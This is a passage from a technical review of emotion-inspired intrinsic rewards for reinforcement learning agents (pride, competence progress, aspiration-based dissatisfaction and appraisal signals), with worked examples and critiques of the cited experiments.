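One possible cause is that the reward hardly depends on batch size. A batch of six images, about a tenth of the maximum, has a 98% chance of containing at least one false label. After a success, an agent that explores at 10% is penalised almost as often as one that explores at 90%, so it has to try rates close to zero to discover that exploring less is better. That would fit the results, in which many pride agents barely changed their exploration and a few cut it sharply. But the surprise agents faced the same problem, so batch size can't be the whole explanation.

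The correlation of −0.237 is also hard to reconcile with the counts. If it is an average over the agents, as the description suggests, 28 agents with a perfect negative correlation and 222 with none would give only −0.112. Assunção and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. They smoothed the figure over 40 episodes, so some agents may have changed direction late in training.

The agents may not have needed the emotion score. Pride is calculated from accuracy alone and rises whenever accuracy rises. The formula adds only noise, so an actor that received the accuracy directly would have at least as much information. Assunção and colleagues don't report testing such an actor, or any other agent without an emotion score. A simple control would give the actor the 0 or 1 from the first image and reward it only for the change in accuracy. If those agents explored in the same way as the original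 ones, the emotion scores would be redundant.

The experiment also does not show that either emotion helps an agent learn its task, because the classifier is frozen and learns nothing from looking at 64 more images. Assunção and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the simplicity of the digit task and the use of only one set of emotion formulas. They also write that agents should be compared with people cautiously.

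### Paying for improvement

Even when a reward for success works as intended, it can lead an agent to choose the nearest achievable goal again and again. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes this problem in agents that choose their own goals, get a reward of 1 for reaching them, and always pick the goal with the highest expected return.

*Competence progress* avoids this by rewarding improvement at reaching a goal instead of success itself. Suppose an agent has three goals and records its success rate over two successive sets of twenty attempts:

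| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Competence progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Top of the stairs | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Locked room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent tends to choose the door if it is rewarded for its recent success rate, and the stairs if it is rewarded for progress. Competence progress, like learning progress, fades once the agent stops improving, but it measures what the agent can do rather than how well it can predict. For example, an agent may predict perfectly that it will fall off the stairs but be unable to prevent it.

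Gershman traces several versions of the idea. In a 2007 system by Schembri and colleagues, multiple "experts" learn different ways of acting, and a selector chooses which one controls the agent. During an initial "childhood" phase, the selector's reward is the chosen expert's temporal-difference error, so the selector learns to give control to experts that are likely to improve. In 2010, Stout and Barto applied a similar idea to skills that take many steps to carry out. These rewards avoid one source of the noisy-TV problem, because the agent does not have to predict every detail of its sensor readings.

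Noise can still affect rewards for growing competence. Suppose an agent's success at some goal depends on a coin flip, so its true success rate is always 0.5. By chance alone, its success rates in two sets of twenty attempts will differ by about 0.13 on average. If the reward is the signed change in success rate, these differences cancel out over time. If it is the absolute change, which ignores whether the agent got better or worse, the agent keeps earning reward for a goal at which it can never improve.

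Rewarding the absolute change can help an agent recover a lost skill, though. If its success rate on the stairs falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because it has been practising elsewhere, the signed change of −0.3 discourages it from returning, while the absolute change of 0.3 encourages it to go back. Gershman objects that rewards which ignore the sign also attract agents to goals that turn out worse than expected, so an agent may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states.

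His own proposal keeps the sign. It scores a goal by its *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors that the agent can expect while pursuing it. Most terms in this sum cancel, which leaves

score = return the agent will actually get − return it currently estimates

If the agent correctly expects a return of 0.9 from the door, the door scores 0. If it expects 0.2 from the stairs but would get 0.6, the stairs score 0.4. An impossible goal from which it expects nothing also scores 0.

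Gershman also describes a mixture that keeps some reward for success. With equal weights on success and improvement, a goal's score is its true return minus half the agent's estimate of that return. The stairs then score 0.5 and the door 0.45, so the agent practises on the stairs. Once it has learned that the stairs are worth 0.6, the reward for improvement has faded and their score drops to 0.3, so the agent goes back to the door, which has the higher return.

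The signed version has a side effect that resembles the bad kind of pride. Suppose the agent overestimates itself and expects 0.8 from a goal that would yield 0.5. Its score for that goal is −0.3, so it avoids the goal and never corrects its estimate. Gershman links this to evidence that people avoid information about their intelligence or attractiveness after a hint that it may be unflattering.

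No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and Gershman says it is not fully worked out as a practical algorithm. One difficulty is that the agent must predict which goals will go better than it expects. The most similar working algorithm he identifies is *Positive Error Bias* (Parker and Sheppard, 2025), which estimates the average temporal-difference error that follows each action and favours actions with a high average.

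Assunção and colleagues call competence progress "analogous to pride" in discussing a 2022 method by Forestier and colleagues that uses it to choose goals. The comparison with people is somewhat firmer here than in the digit experiment, because Gershman cites studies in which adults, and in one case four-year-olds, preferred tasks at which they were improving. As with boredom, though, this evidence supports the formula more than the name "pride". *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) starts from a different psychological idea, linking such rewards to a basic need for competence.

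### Would pride make an agent persist?

Whether the reward encourages persistence depends on which version the agent receives. Suppose the agent has succeeded in 12 of its last 20 attempts at a difficult maze, and the next attempt fails and displaces a success from the record. Its success rate drops from 0.60 to 0.55. A reward equal to the success rate is still 0.55, so the agent has a reason to try again. A reward equal to the change in success rate, or competence progress, is −0.05, and a run of failures brings a series of such penalties. Competence progress can therefore drive an agent away from a task during a setback, when persistence would be most useful.

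A reward based on an agent's success rate stays at zero until the first success, so it can't keep the agent going through the long initial search that makes sparse rewards difficult. It also favours easy goals, and it declines slowly when a goal becomes impossible. If someone blocks the exit, the agent may need 20 failed attempts before its recorded success rate falls to zero.

People show a similar stubbornness. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) had participants choose repeatedly between goals. To complete a goal, participants had to keep selecting it until they reached a set target. They gave too much weight to past progress and too little to which goal was likely to succeed. A model in which accumulated progress adds "momentum" to a goal explained their choices better than the alternative models. The experiment did not measure pride, but the model's momentum term works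 much like a reward for past success.

Gershman notes that sticking with a goal can still be worthwhile when many goals compete for attention or rewards are sparse. This work does not test whether a pride-like reward would produce useful persistence in an agent. Assunção and colleagues measured the size of the next batch, and Gershman offers only theory. A direct test would give agents a hard goal with occasional setbacks and an easy alternative. It would compare agents rewarded for their success rate, agents rewarded for increases in that rate, and agents given neither reward, measuring how often they return to the hard goal after a failure and how much task reward they eventually earn.

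## Dissatisfaction: rewards measured against an aspiration or an expectation

How satisfied people are with an outcome depends partly on what they compare it with. Someone may compare a salary with the one they had hoped for, which psychologists call an *aspiration level*. People also get used to good things, a process called *habituation*, so a pay rise brings less pleasure after a few months. Both tendencies make people less happy, so it is puzzling that they exist. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an explanation by building both into the reward of a learning agent.

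### The formula

Their reward is a sum of three terms:

reward = w1 × r + w2 × (r − Q(s, a)) + w3 × (r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward for the latest step, Q(s, a) is the agent's estimated value of the action it just took, and ρ (rho) is the aspiration level. The weights lie between 0 and 1.

The *comparison* term, r − ρ, is negative whenever the reward r is below the aspiration level ρ, which the designer sets in advance. If food gives a reward of 1 and ρ is 0.9, the term is 0.1 at the food and −0.9 at every empty cell. The *expectation* term, r − Q(s, a), models habituation. It is 1 on the first visit to the food and shrinks as the agent's estimate rises.

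The expectation term resembles a temporal-difference error, but it leaves out the value of the next state, so it does not settle at zero when the agent's estimates are accurate. If an agent correctly values a step at 10 and receives a reward of 1, the term is −9, although nothing went worse than the agent predicted. Dubey and colleagues chose this short-range version deliberately and note that it ends up negative in many environments.

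*Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* uses "aspiration" differently. Its agents aim for a set expected return, whereas the agents of Dubey and colleagues still aim for the highest return possible.

### A corridor with four cells

A small example shows how dissatisfaction can help. Four cells lie in a row, with food in the last one. The agent starts in the first cell and can move left, move right or stay. All its values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and the aspiration level is 0.95.

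Suppose the agent receives only the comparison term and begins by staying where it is. Its reward is −0.95, so the value of staying falls from 0 to −0.095. Untried actions still have a value of 0, which is now higher, so it soon moves right. The same thing happens in the next cell. The agent may step back once, but then the value of that move also drops below 0. When it reaches the food, its reward is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and it stays there.

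With only the task reward, every value stays at zero until the agent finds the food, so in the second cell it is as likely to turn back as to go on. The expectation term alone doesn't help, because it is also zero until then (0 − 0 = 0).

### Results in larger grids

Dubey and colleagues then used a 7 × 7 grid with inner walls. The agent started in one corner area, and food with a reward of 1 lay in the opposite one, about 12 steps away by the best route. One move in ten did not go in the chosen direction. Two poison cells gave a reward of −1 per visit, and two "sinkholes" held the agent in place 95% of the time.

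They tested three versions of the task. In the simplest, the agent could stay on the food and keep collecting. In the second, it jumped to a random cell each time it reached the food. In the third, it could stay, but the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. The scores below are total task reward, averaged over 100 grids, and exclude the added terms.

| Version | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
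|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent jumps after each success (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The comparison term alone raised the score by 59% when the food stayed put, doubled it when the agent had to find its way back, and more than tripled it when the food moved. The expectation term made little difference in the two stable versions. With moving food, it helped a lot on its own and added another 7% when combined with the comparison term.

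### The comparison term is an optimistic start

The comparison term is equivalent to *optimistic initialisation*, a much older technique in which the designer sets the agent's initial value estimates higher than the true values. Each action the agent tries then returns less than estimated, so the agent moves on to actions it has not tried.

To see the equivalence, leave out the expectation term and write c for w3 × ρ, the constant that the comparison term subtracts at every step. The error in the Q-learning rule is then

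(w1 + w3) × r − c + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Now define a second table, P, whose entries are all higher than those of Q by c/(1 − γ). Replacing Q with P − c/(1 − γ) adds −γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) to the expression, which equals c and cancels the −c. What remains is

(w1 + w3) × r + γ × max P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)

This is ordinary Q-learning on the task reward multiplied by a constant. The aspiration level only changes the starting value of P, from zero to w3 × ρ/(1 − γ). The two tables differ by the same amount everywhere, so they always rank the actions in the same order. Given the same random numbers, the two agents make identical choices at every step.

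This holds in the corridor. With ρ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the optimistic agent starts with values of 95. If it stays in the first cell, the value of staying becomes 95 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 95 − 95) = 94.905, which is the same drop of 0.095 as before.

The equivalence holds only if the aspiration level is fixed, the agent stores its values in a table and the task never ends. If the task can end early, a constant penalty also gives the agent a reason to end it. All the grid experiments meet these conditions except one, in which the aspiration level changes.

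Mixing the task reward with the comparison term therefore only lowers the aspiration level. The best mixture for the stationary food had w1 = w3 = 0.4 and ρ = 0.9, which is equivalent to a pure comparison with ρ = 0.45. It scored 2,095, and the pure comparison with ρ = 0.9 scored 2,097, so the exact level hardly mattered there.

The equivalence also explains why an aspiration level can be too high or too low. In the version with jumps, the best level was 0.05, equivalent to starting values of 5. The agent received about 0.06 per step over its life, which corresponds to an average value of about 6. The best aspiration was therefore close to what a competent agent could get. A much higher level makes the agent revisit everything many times before its values become realistic. A level of −0.1 gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for every step in an empty cell, and Dubey and colleagues expect such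 an agent never to find the food.

In theory, optimistic initial values can also make learning much faster. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons for tasks without randomness. If values start at zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If each step instead carries a penalty of 1, learning time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) draws the same contrast between low and optimistic initial values. Whether an initial value is optimistic depends on the reward, and *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example where zero is pessimistic under one reward and optimistic under another.

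### The expectation term makes the agent short-sighted

The expectation term subtracts w2 × Q(s, a) from the reward, and the Q-learning rule already subtracts Q(s, a) once. Writing R for the rest of the reward, (w1 + w2 + w3) × r − w3 × ρ, the error becomes

R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − (1 + w2) × Q(s, a)

Taking out the factor 1 + w2 gives

(1 + w2) × [R/(1 + w2) + γ/(1 + w2) × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

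The expression in square brackets is an ordinary Q-learning error with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w2). The factor in front multiplies the learning rate. An agent with an expectation term therefore behaves like one that learns faster and discounts future rewards more heavily.

The change in discounting can be drastic. Dubey and colleagues set γ to 0.99 throughout. A weight of 0.1 on the expectation term reduces this to 0.90, and a weight of 0.6 reduces it to 0.62. A reward 12 steps away then counts for 28% of its undiscounted value with the smaller weight and 0.3% with the larger, compared with 89% without the expectation term.

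Unlike a fixed aspiration level, this can change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.62, an agent prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 5 four steps later, because the later reward's discounted value is only about 0.73. This drawback could not appear in the grids because they contained only one kind of food.

Short-sightedness is useful when the food moves, because the agent has less to unlearn. If the agent stays on the food in the corridor for long enough, the value of staying approaches 100 for the task-only agent, 5 for the comparison-only agent and 1.04 for the agent with both terms (at full weight). Suppose the food then disappears and the agent stays where it is, still learning at a rate of 0.1. The task-only agent's estimate of the value of staying shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes almost 700 steps to halve. The estimate reaches zero after about 50 steps for the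 comparison-only agent and after 7 for the agent with both terms.

An agent with a lower discount factor, a higher learning rate and optimistic initial values would behave the same way without any emotion-like term. Dubey and colleagues tuned the learning rate but not the discount factor, and they acknowledge not studying in detail how discounting interacts with their terms. The tuning of the learning rate was also uneven, because their search stopped at 0.9 but the best expectation-only agent for moving food combined that rate with a weight of 0.9, giving an effective rate of 1.71.

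### Sparse rewards and "aversion" to food

Comparison was less successful in a 13 × 13 grid, where the best route took about 24 steps and the agent jumped to a random cell after each success. Agents without the comparison term earned very little. The comparison-only agent scored 103, the agent with expectation and comparison scored 130, and the agent with all three terms scored 134.

In a simplified version of this grid, with no hazards and a return to the start after each success, the comparison-only agent spent more time near the food than on it. From the cell next to the food, its learned route to the food took three steps instead of one. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the agent developed an aversion to the food because every success sent it back to the starting cells, whose values kept falling.

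They reproduced the effect in the corridor by setting the aspiration level to 0.6 instead of the best level, 0.2. By step 60, the agent was moving left in the first cell and staying put in the second. By step 100, it had returned to the correct policy.

Optimistic initialisation offers a simple explanation of the corridor result. An aspiration level of 0.6 is equivalent to starting values of 60, but even the best policy gets food only once every three or four steps, which is worth about 25 to 33. The agent corrects these overestimates most for the moves it makes most often, so the wrong moves look better until it has tried them often enough. The aversion is therefore a temporary excess of exploration.

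In the large grid, however, the penalties after returning to the start are too small to make the food unattractive. The aspiration level there was 0.001, so the penalties for wandering forever add up to at most 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, a tenth of the reward for one piece of food.

The detours may instead come from a discount factor that is too high. At 0.99, food three steps away is worth 98% as much as food one step away, and random slips can easily hide a 2% difference. An expectation weight of 0.6 reduces that 98% to 38%, which makes the direct route easier to identify. Giving the comparison-only agent a discount factor of 0.62 would test this explanation.

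Dubey and colleagues also tried reducing the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life. In the simplified grid, this raised the comparison-only agent's score from 132 to 145. They write that it also beat the agent with expectation and comparison, but they report the same mean (145.15) and standard deviation (11.13) for both. The size of the improvement is also puzzling, because the reduction changes each reward by only 0.0001.

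### Choosing between ten options

Changing aspirations had a clearer effect in *multi-armed bandits*, tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") with unknown average payouts. Dubey and colleagues used ten arms whose payouts varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent made 5,000 choices, and the scores are averages over 2,000 rounds.

| Arms | Task reward only | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
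|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm averages 1, others between −1 and 0.9 | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Best arm averages 1, others between 0.87 and 0.97 | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| As in the first row, but reshuffled halfway | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,559 |
| Averages drift at every step | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

In the first row, much of the gain from a fixed aspiration probably comes from avoiding random choices. The best aspiration level was 3.5. Almost every payout falls below that, so the agent tries all the arms without needing random choices, and it did best with none. The task-only agent did best with 10% random choices, which lost it roughly 470 points over 5,000 steps, more than the gap between the two agents.

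A rising aspiration did even better. When the aspiration rises, only the arms that the agent chooses afterwards lose value. The neglected arms keep their estimates from when the aspiration was lower, so they become attractive again and the agent retries them. Optimistic initial values cannot do this because they act only once. But a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried arms scored 4,876, more than any of the aspiration agents.

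When the arms were nearly equal, comparison had no measurable effect on the score. There was little to gain, because even choosing at random would earn about 4,640 out of a possible 5,000. But the agent's own reward averaged about −2.5 per choice. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the "paradox of choice", the idea that having many options can leave people less satisfied.

When the arms' rewards drifted, the agent with a fixed aspiration did worse than the agent that used the task reward alone. The best changing aspiration started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at every step, ending at about 26.5. The agent with this rising aspiration earned the most task reward of the three, even though its own reward kept falling.

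### Was the comparison fair?

Dubey and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest task score. They tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspiration levels, learning rates and rates of random action, on the same 100 grids they used for the final scores.

This slightly favoured the comparison-only agents. When values start at zero and the learning rate is fixed, multiplying the reward by a constant multiplies every value and leaves the agent's choices unchanged. All ten weights for the task-only agent therefore produce the same agent, while the comparison-only agent had about twenty different versions, one for each aspiration level. Luck will make the best of twenty look somewhat better than it really is, but with 100 grids it might add a few dozen points, far less than the 775-point gap with stationary food.

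The choice of baseline matters much more. Every agent in the main experiments started with values of zero, so the task-only agent had no reason to explore beyond its random actions. Dubey and colleagues report that they tested their method against optimistic initialisation in a supplementary test and found that comparison "cannot be reduced to" it. The algebra shows that it can be, for a fixed aspiration level in these grids. A test could still find a difference if it used starting values other than w3 × ρ/(1 − γ), included the expectation term or let the aspiration change.

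The doubled and tripled scores are therefore good evidence that optimism helps a Q-learning agent explore, but they don't show that dissatisfaction has any further benefit. Dubey and colleagues have published their code, so it would be easy to run the task-only agent with the matching initial values.

### Subtracting a constant in larger systems

In larger systems, subtracting a constant from the reward can be more convenient than setting high initial values, even if it adds nothing new in a small table. The agent in these systems calculates its values from a set of features or with a neural network, so the designer has no table to fill in.

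Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, used this trick eight years before Dubey and colleagues, without referring to emotion. Their agent divides every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward it receives, then subtracts 1 − γ at each step. The subtractions add up to 1, so starting its value estimates at zero is equivalent to expecting one reward as large as the first. The designer does not need to know the scale of the rewards in advance.

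They tested the method on two Atari games, with 30 runs per setting. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road to score, the method sped up learning. In Private Eye, which has penalties to avoid, the optimistic agent was more reckless and took much longer to learn that a situation was bad.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to neural networks. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration across five tasks with sparse rewards, including Mountain Car. The equivalence is only approximate here, because training a network on one state also changes its estimates for others. It relies on the network still estimating values near zero for unfamiliar states.

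The results of Sun and colleagues also point to a problem with curiosity rewards. When they added a standard novelty bonus, which is always positive, to a deep Q-learning agent, the agent explored worse than with no bonus. At first almost everything is new, so the agent receives the bonus wherever it goes. The actions it has tried gain value while the untried ones stay near zero, which is the opposite of an optimistic start. When they subtracted a constant to make the bonus always negative, the agent explored better than with no bonus.

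Researchers still choose the constant by trial and error, and Sun and colleagues say they have no theory for it. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) shifts rewards downward to correct under-exploration in an agent that adjusts another algorithm's settings while that algorithm runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) proposes an adaptive version of the shift.

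### Other models of habituation

Dubey and colleagues treat the agent's total reward as a rough stand-in for happiness. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had proposed the temporal-difference error instead. The two definitions differ for an agent that has learned a predictable world perfectly. Its temporal-difference error is zero, so by Daswani and Leike's definition it is neither happy nor unhappy. But Dubey and colleagues' expectation term is negative whenever such an agent has good things ahead of it.

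Research on people fits the error-based definition better. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a learning task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. They found that people's happiness from moment to moment depended on what they were learning about their chances of a reward, not on how much they received.

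Gershman links habituation to his proposal that agents choose goals by expected prediction error. He cites evidence that lottery winners are generally no happier than other people, and that a food becomes less pleasant as people keep eating it. In the corridor, the food keeps a value of 1.04 with expectation and comparison, so the agent stays until the food moves. An agent that chose its goals purely by expected prediction error would instead lose interest in the food once it had learned the way there, even if the food never moved.

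## Combining several emotional appraisals into one reward

Dubey and colleagues combined two extra signals with the task reward and used a search to choose the weights. Other researchers have used the same method with more signals, usually taken from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from evaluations of qualities such as novelty and control.

### Four appraisals in one sum

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *Learning by Appraising*, built a reward from four appraisals, developing an approach they had first published in 2011. In outline, the reward is

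reward = w0 × task reward + w1 × novelty + w2 × relevance + w3 × control + w4 × valence

*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019), which criticises the approach, summarises where the four numbers come from:

- *Novelty* depends on how often the agent has already tried this action in this state.
- *Motivational relevance* depends on the estimated distance to the state with the highest value.
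- *Control* depends on the Bellman error, which is the expected temporal-difference error. A large error means little control.
- *Valence*, or pleasantness, comes directly from the agent's value estimates.

The table shows one step, calculated with simplified formulas. A foraging agent compares a move it has rarely tried with a familiar move close to food. The agent catches nothing with either move, so the task reward is zero for both.

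| Appraisal | Simplified formula | Weight | Unfamiliar move | Familiar move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.5^n after n earlier tries | 0.3 | 0.25 (n = 2) | 0.001 (n = 10) |
| Relevance | 1/(1 + d) at distance d | 0.1 | 0.25 (d = 3) | 0.5 (d = 1) |
| Control | 1 − size of the error | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Valence | Value ÷ highest value | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.230 | 0.240 |

The familiar move earns a slightly higher reward. If the weight on novelty rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the unfamiliar move earns 0.255 and has the higher reward. The weights therefore determine whether the agent explores or stays near the food.

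Valence should be scaled because it feeds the agent's own value estimates back into its reward. Adding 0.1 × Q(s, a) unscaled would raise the effective discount factor, whereas the expectation term of Dubey and colleagues, which has the opposite sign, lowers it. With γ = 0.99, the effective discount factor would be 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so more distant rewards would count for more and the values could grow without limit. Dividing by the highest value, as in the table, keeps the term between 0 and 1.

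Nobody knows good weights in advance, so the designer runs the agent for a whole lifetime with each of many weight combinations and keeps the one with the highest task score. Only the ratios between the weights may matter, as in the worm experiment, where Singh and colleagues searched only over ratios.

Sequeira and colleagues tested their agents in several foraging worlds where the agents perceived only part of their surroundings. With the best weights, the appraisal agents did better than standard agents that pursued only the task. The researchers credit much of this advantage to the appraisals making up for limited perception. The worm-hunter in the earlier experiment benefited for the same reason, with only one added term that rewarded actions it had not taken recently. Novelty alone might therefore account for much of the gain here too. Comparing agents that use all four appraisals with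 agents that use only novelty would test this.

*Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* objects that the appraisals are standard techniques under new names. For example, novelty is an exploration bonus, and Bellman error was already commonly used to guide learning. The objection is largely right, but it applies to the emotional vocabulary and doesn't undermine the performance gain. Appraisal theory may still be useful as a list of quantities worth trying.

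### A longer list, and robots that switch behaviour

Marinier and Laird (2008) took a larger set of appraisals from the psychologist Klaus Scherer. Moerland and colleagues list eight of them. Suddenness, pleasantness and relevance concern what the agent senses. Outcome probability, discrepancy from expectation, conduciveness to the goal, control and power require the agent to interpret the situation. Marinier and Laird added the appraisals to Soar, a general-purpose architecture for modelling human thought, and combined them into a single "feeling" that served as the reward for learning in mazes.

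This design has a firmer basis in psychology than the four-term sum, but its results are harder to interpret. If an agent learns faster, the cause could be any of the eight interacting appraisals or the extra knowledge that some of them require, such as whether a step leads towards the exit.

Gadanho and Hallam had used emotions as reward some years earlier, in a simulation of a small two-wheeled robot with noisy sensors. In their first attempt, on a simple foraging task, emotions that evaluated the robot's general situation did not work as a direct reward for Q-learning, though they looked promising as a way to adjust the learning parameters. They probably failed as a reward because a general evaluation barely changes from one action to the next. A robot low on energy is "distressed" whether it has just turned left or right, so the robot can't learn from the reward which turn was better.

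Gadanho and Hallam (1999), in *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control*, then examined whether emotions could also signal when a learning robot should interrupt its current behaviour, as they often seem to do in animals. The robot chose between ready-made behaviours instead of individual motor commands, and the difficulty was knowing when to switch between them. In their 2001 architecture, which Gadanho (2003) describes, the emotion system both supplies the reward and triggers the switches. Built-in emotions define the robot's goals, and the robot learns which emotions to associate with each behaviour in each situation.

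An emotional reward is easier to use when the robot switches between behaviours, because a behaviour such as following a wall lasts long enough to change the robot's situation and can therefore affect the emotion. Another option is to reward the change in the robot's overall well-being instead of its level, much as a robot that charges its battery is rewarded when a drive falls. Such a reward hardly alters which policy is best, because gains and losses nearly cancel when the robot returns to an earlier state.

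### What a search finds without a list of emotions

A designer can search a large space of reward functions and examine the ones that yield the highest fitness, instead of starting from psychology. Singh and colleagues did this in a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in different corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes one step after the agent opens the box, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals.

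The boxes stay in the same place during an agent's life but can move between lives, which gives six possible worlds. The search covered 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the boxes' states (open, closed or just opened), and none could depend on the agent's location. The table compares the best of these functions with the best one that rewarded only eating, in lifetimes of 10,000 steps.

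| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating only |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

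The best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes, even though opening a box adds nothing to its fitness. It also gives a larger reward for a meal when both boxes are open. Agents with this reward function run back and forth between the boxes. This yields more food than waiting beside one box, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other box usually takes less. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly wait beside one box.

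The −0.005 reward for hunger in the second column works like an aspiration level. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lifetime of hunger is worth about −0.5, so starting values near zero are optimistic. Singh and colleagues also tried rewarding eating while giving exactly zero for hunger. Those agents ate far less, presumably because their starting values were not optimistic.

In a harder version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward was −0.05 for most hungry steps but only −0.01 when the agent had just opened a box. This small difference was enough to make agents "play" with empty boxes for 10,000 steps. They learned the route and how to open the boxes, so they could start eating as soon as food appeared. Too much play was harmful, though. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even longer but often didn't stop to eat.

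### Evolving the signals themselves

This search could only choose numbers for situations that the researchers had listed. *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2016) describes a search that also invents the formulas. It uses *genetic programming*, which evolves mathematical expressions in the following way:

1. The program creates a population of random reward functions. Their ingredients are quantities the agent already tracks, such as its number of visits to a state, the value of an action or the estimated distance to a goal.
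2. An agent learns with each reward function in a set of foraging worlds, and its score is the number of prey it catches.
3. The best reward functions survive. The program alters the others by changing parts at random (mutation) or by swapping parts between two functions (crossover).
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the scores stop improving.

The worlds had different difficulties. One contained a fence that took more attempts to cross each time, up to 30, and in another the value of the prey changed with the season. Sequeira and colleagues then examined the winning formulas and extracted five signals:

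- *Fitness* is the estimated task reward for an action.
- *Value* is the estimated long-term return from an action.
- *Advantage* compares an action with the best one available. If the best action is worth 0.9 and this one 0.6, it is −0.3.
- *Predictability* is the probability that an action leads to a particular state.
- *Novelty* measures how new a state is, with the sign reversed, so a familiar state has the higher number.

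The researchers found clear similarities between these signals and the main dimensions of appraisal theory. Because the search did not favour emotion-like formulas, they take the similarities as support for the idea that appraisals are a good source of information for a learner.

The support is fairly weak, because the quantities available to the search already included visit counts and values. A search that combines visit counts will probably produce something like novelty, and one that combines values, something like pleasantness. The list of appraisal dimensions is also broad enough to match many signals. The more useful finding is that the search kept these quantities and dropped others.

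The five signals also worked outside the environments in which they had evolved. Sequeira and colleagues built larger and more complex environments based on the game Pac-Man and combined the signals in a weighted sum. The best sums led to better play than the task reward alone. But the researchers searched for new weights in these environments, so the experiment shows that the signals transfer but doesn't show whether a reward function with its weights already set would too.

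### Are the comparisons fair?

An appraisal based on distance to the goal may give the agent information that the task-only agent it is compared with lacks, depending on where the distance comes from. In the four-appraisal reward, the goal is whichever state the agent currently values most, so the agent must find something valuable before the appraisal can guide it. If the agent also estimates the distance from its own experience, the task-only agent has the same information but doesn't use it. If the designer supplies the distances, the appraisal gives the agent partial knowledge of the environment's layout.

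The objection is stronger for Marinier and Laird's maze agents. To judge whether a step is conducive to reaching the exit, an agent needs some idea of where the exit is. A task-only agent without that knowledge is a poor baseline, because the comparison measures the combined value of the knowledge and the emotions. A better baseline would receive the same knowledge as part of its state.

Distance to a goal was one of the inputs available for evolving the signals, but none of the five final signals measures it, which suggests that an explicit distance measure isn't essential. Value may provide similar information, since it tends to rise as the agent approaches a goal.

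Another problem is that the weight search uses the task score to choose the reward, so an agent with tuned weights has in effect benefited from thousands of earlier lifetimes. Testing each of the 54,000 reward functions in the box experiment for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps takes about 108 billion steps in total, and more when the search also varies the learning rate. A designer with only one grid to solve would do far better to spend a tiny fraction of those steps training an agent on that grid.

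Singh and colleagues answer that the search and the agent solve different problems. The search looks for a reward that suits a whole family of environments, much as evolution gave animals a liking for exploration and play. Each agent must then learn its own environment from scratch. Their box experiment supports this well, because the reward function had no access to the agent's location and so could not store the route to the boxes. It could store only what all six worlds had in common, which was that opening boxes leads to food. They also chose the best learning rate and exploration rate separately for every reward function, so the agents rewarded for eating were tuned as thoroughly as the others.

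The reply is less convincing for worlds outside the original family, because the search used the same six worlds as the final scoring and the Pac-Man experiment needed new weights. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* states outright that the learned reward functions fail to generalise. Testing the stronger claim would mean fixing the weights in one set of worlds, then measuring the agent's score in a different set without further search.

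### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers combine several emotion-like signals, and all of them report experiments. Only one puts the signals into the reward.

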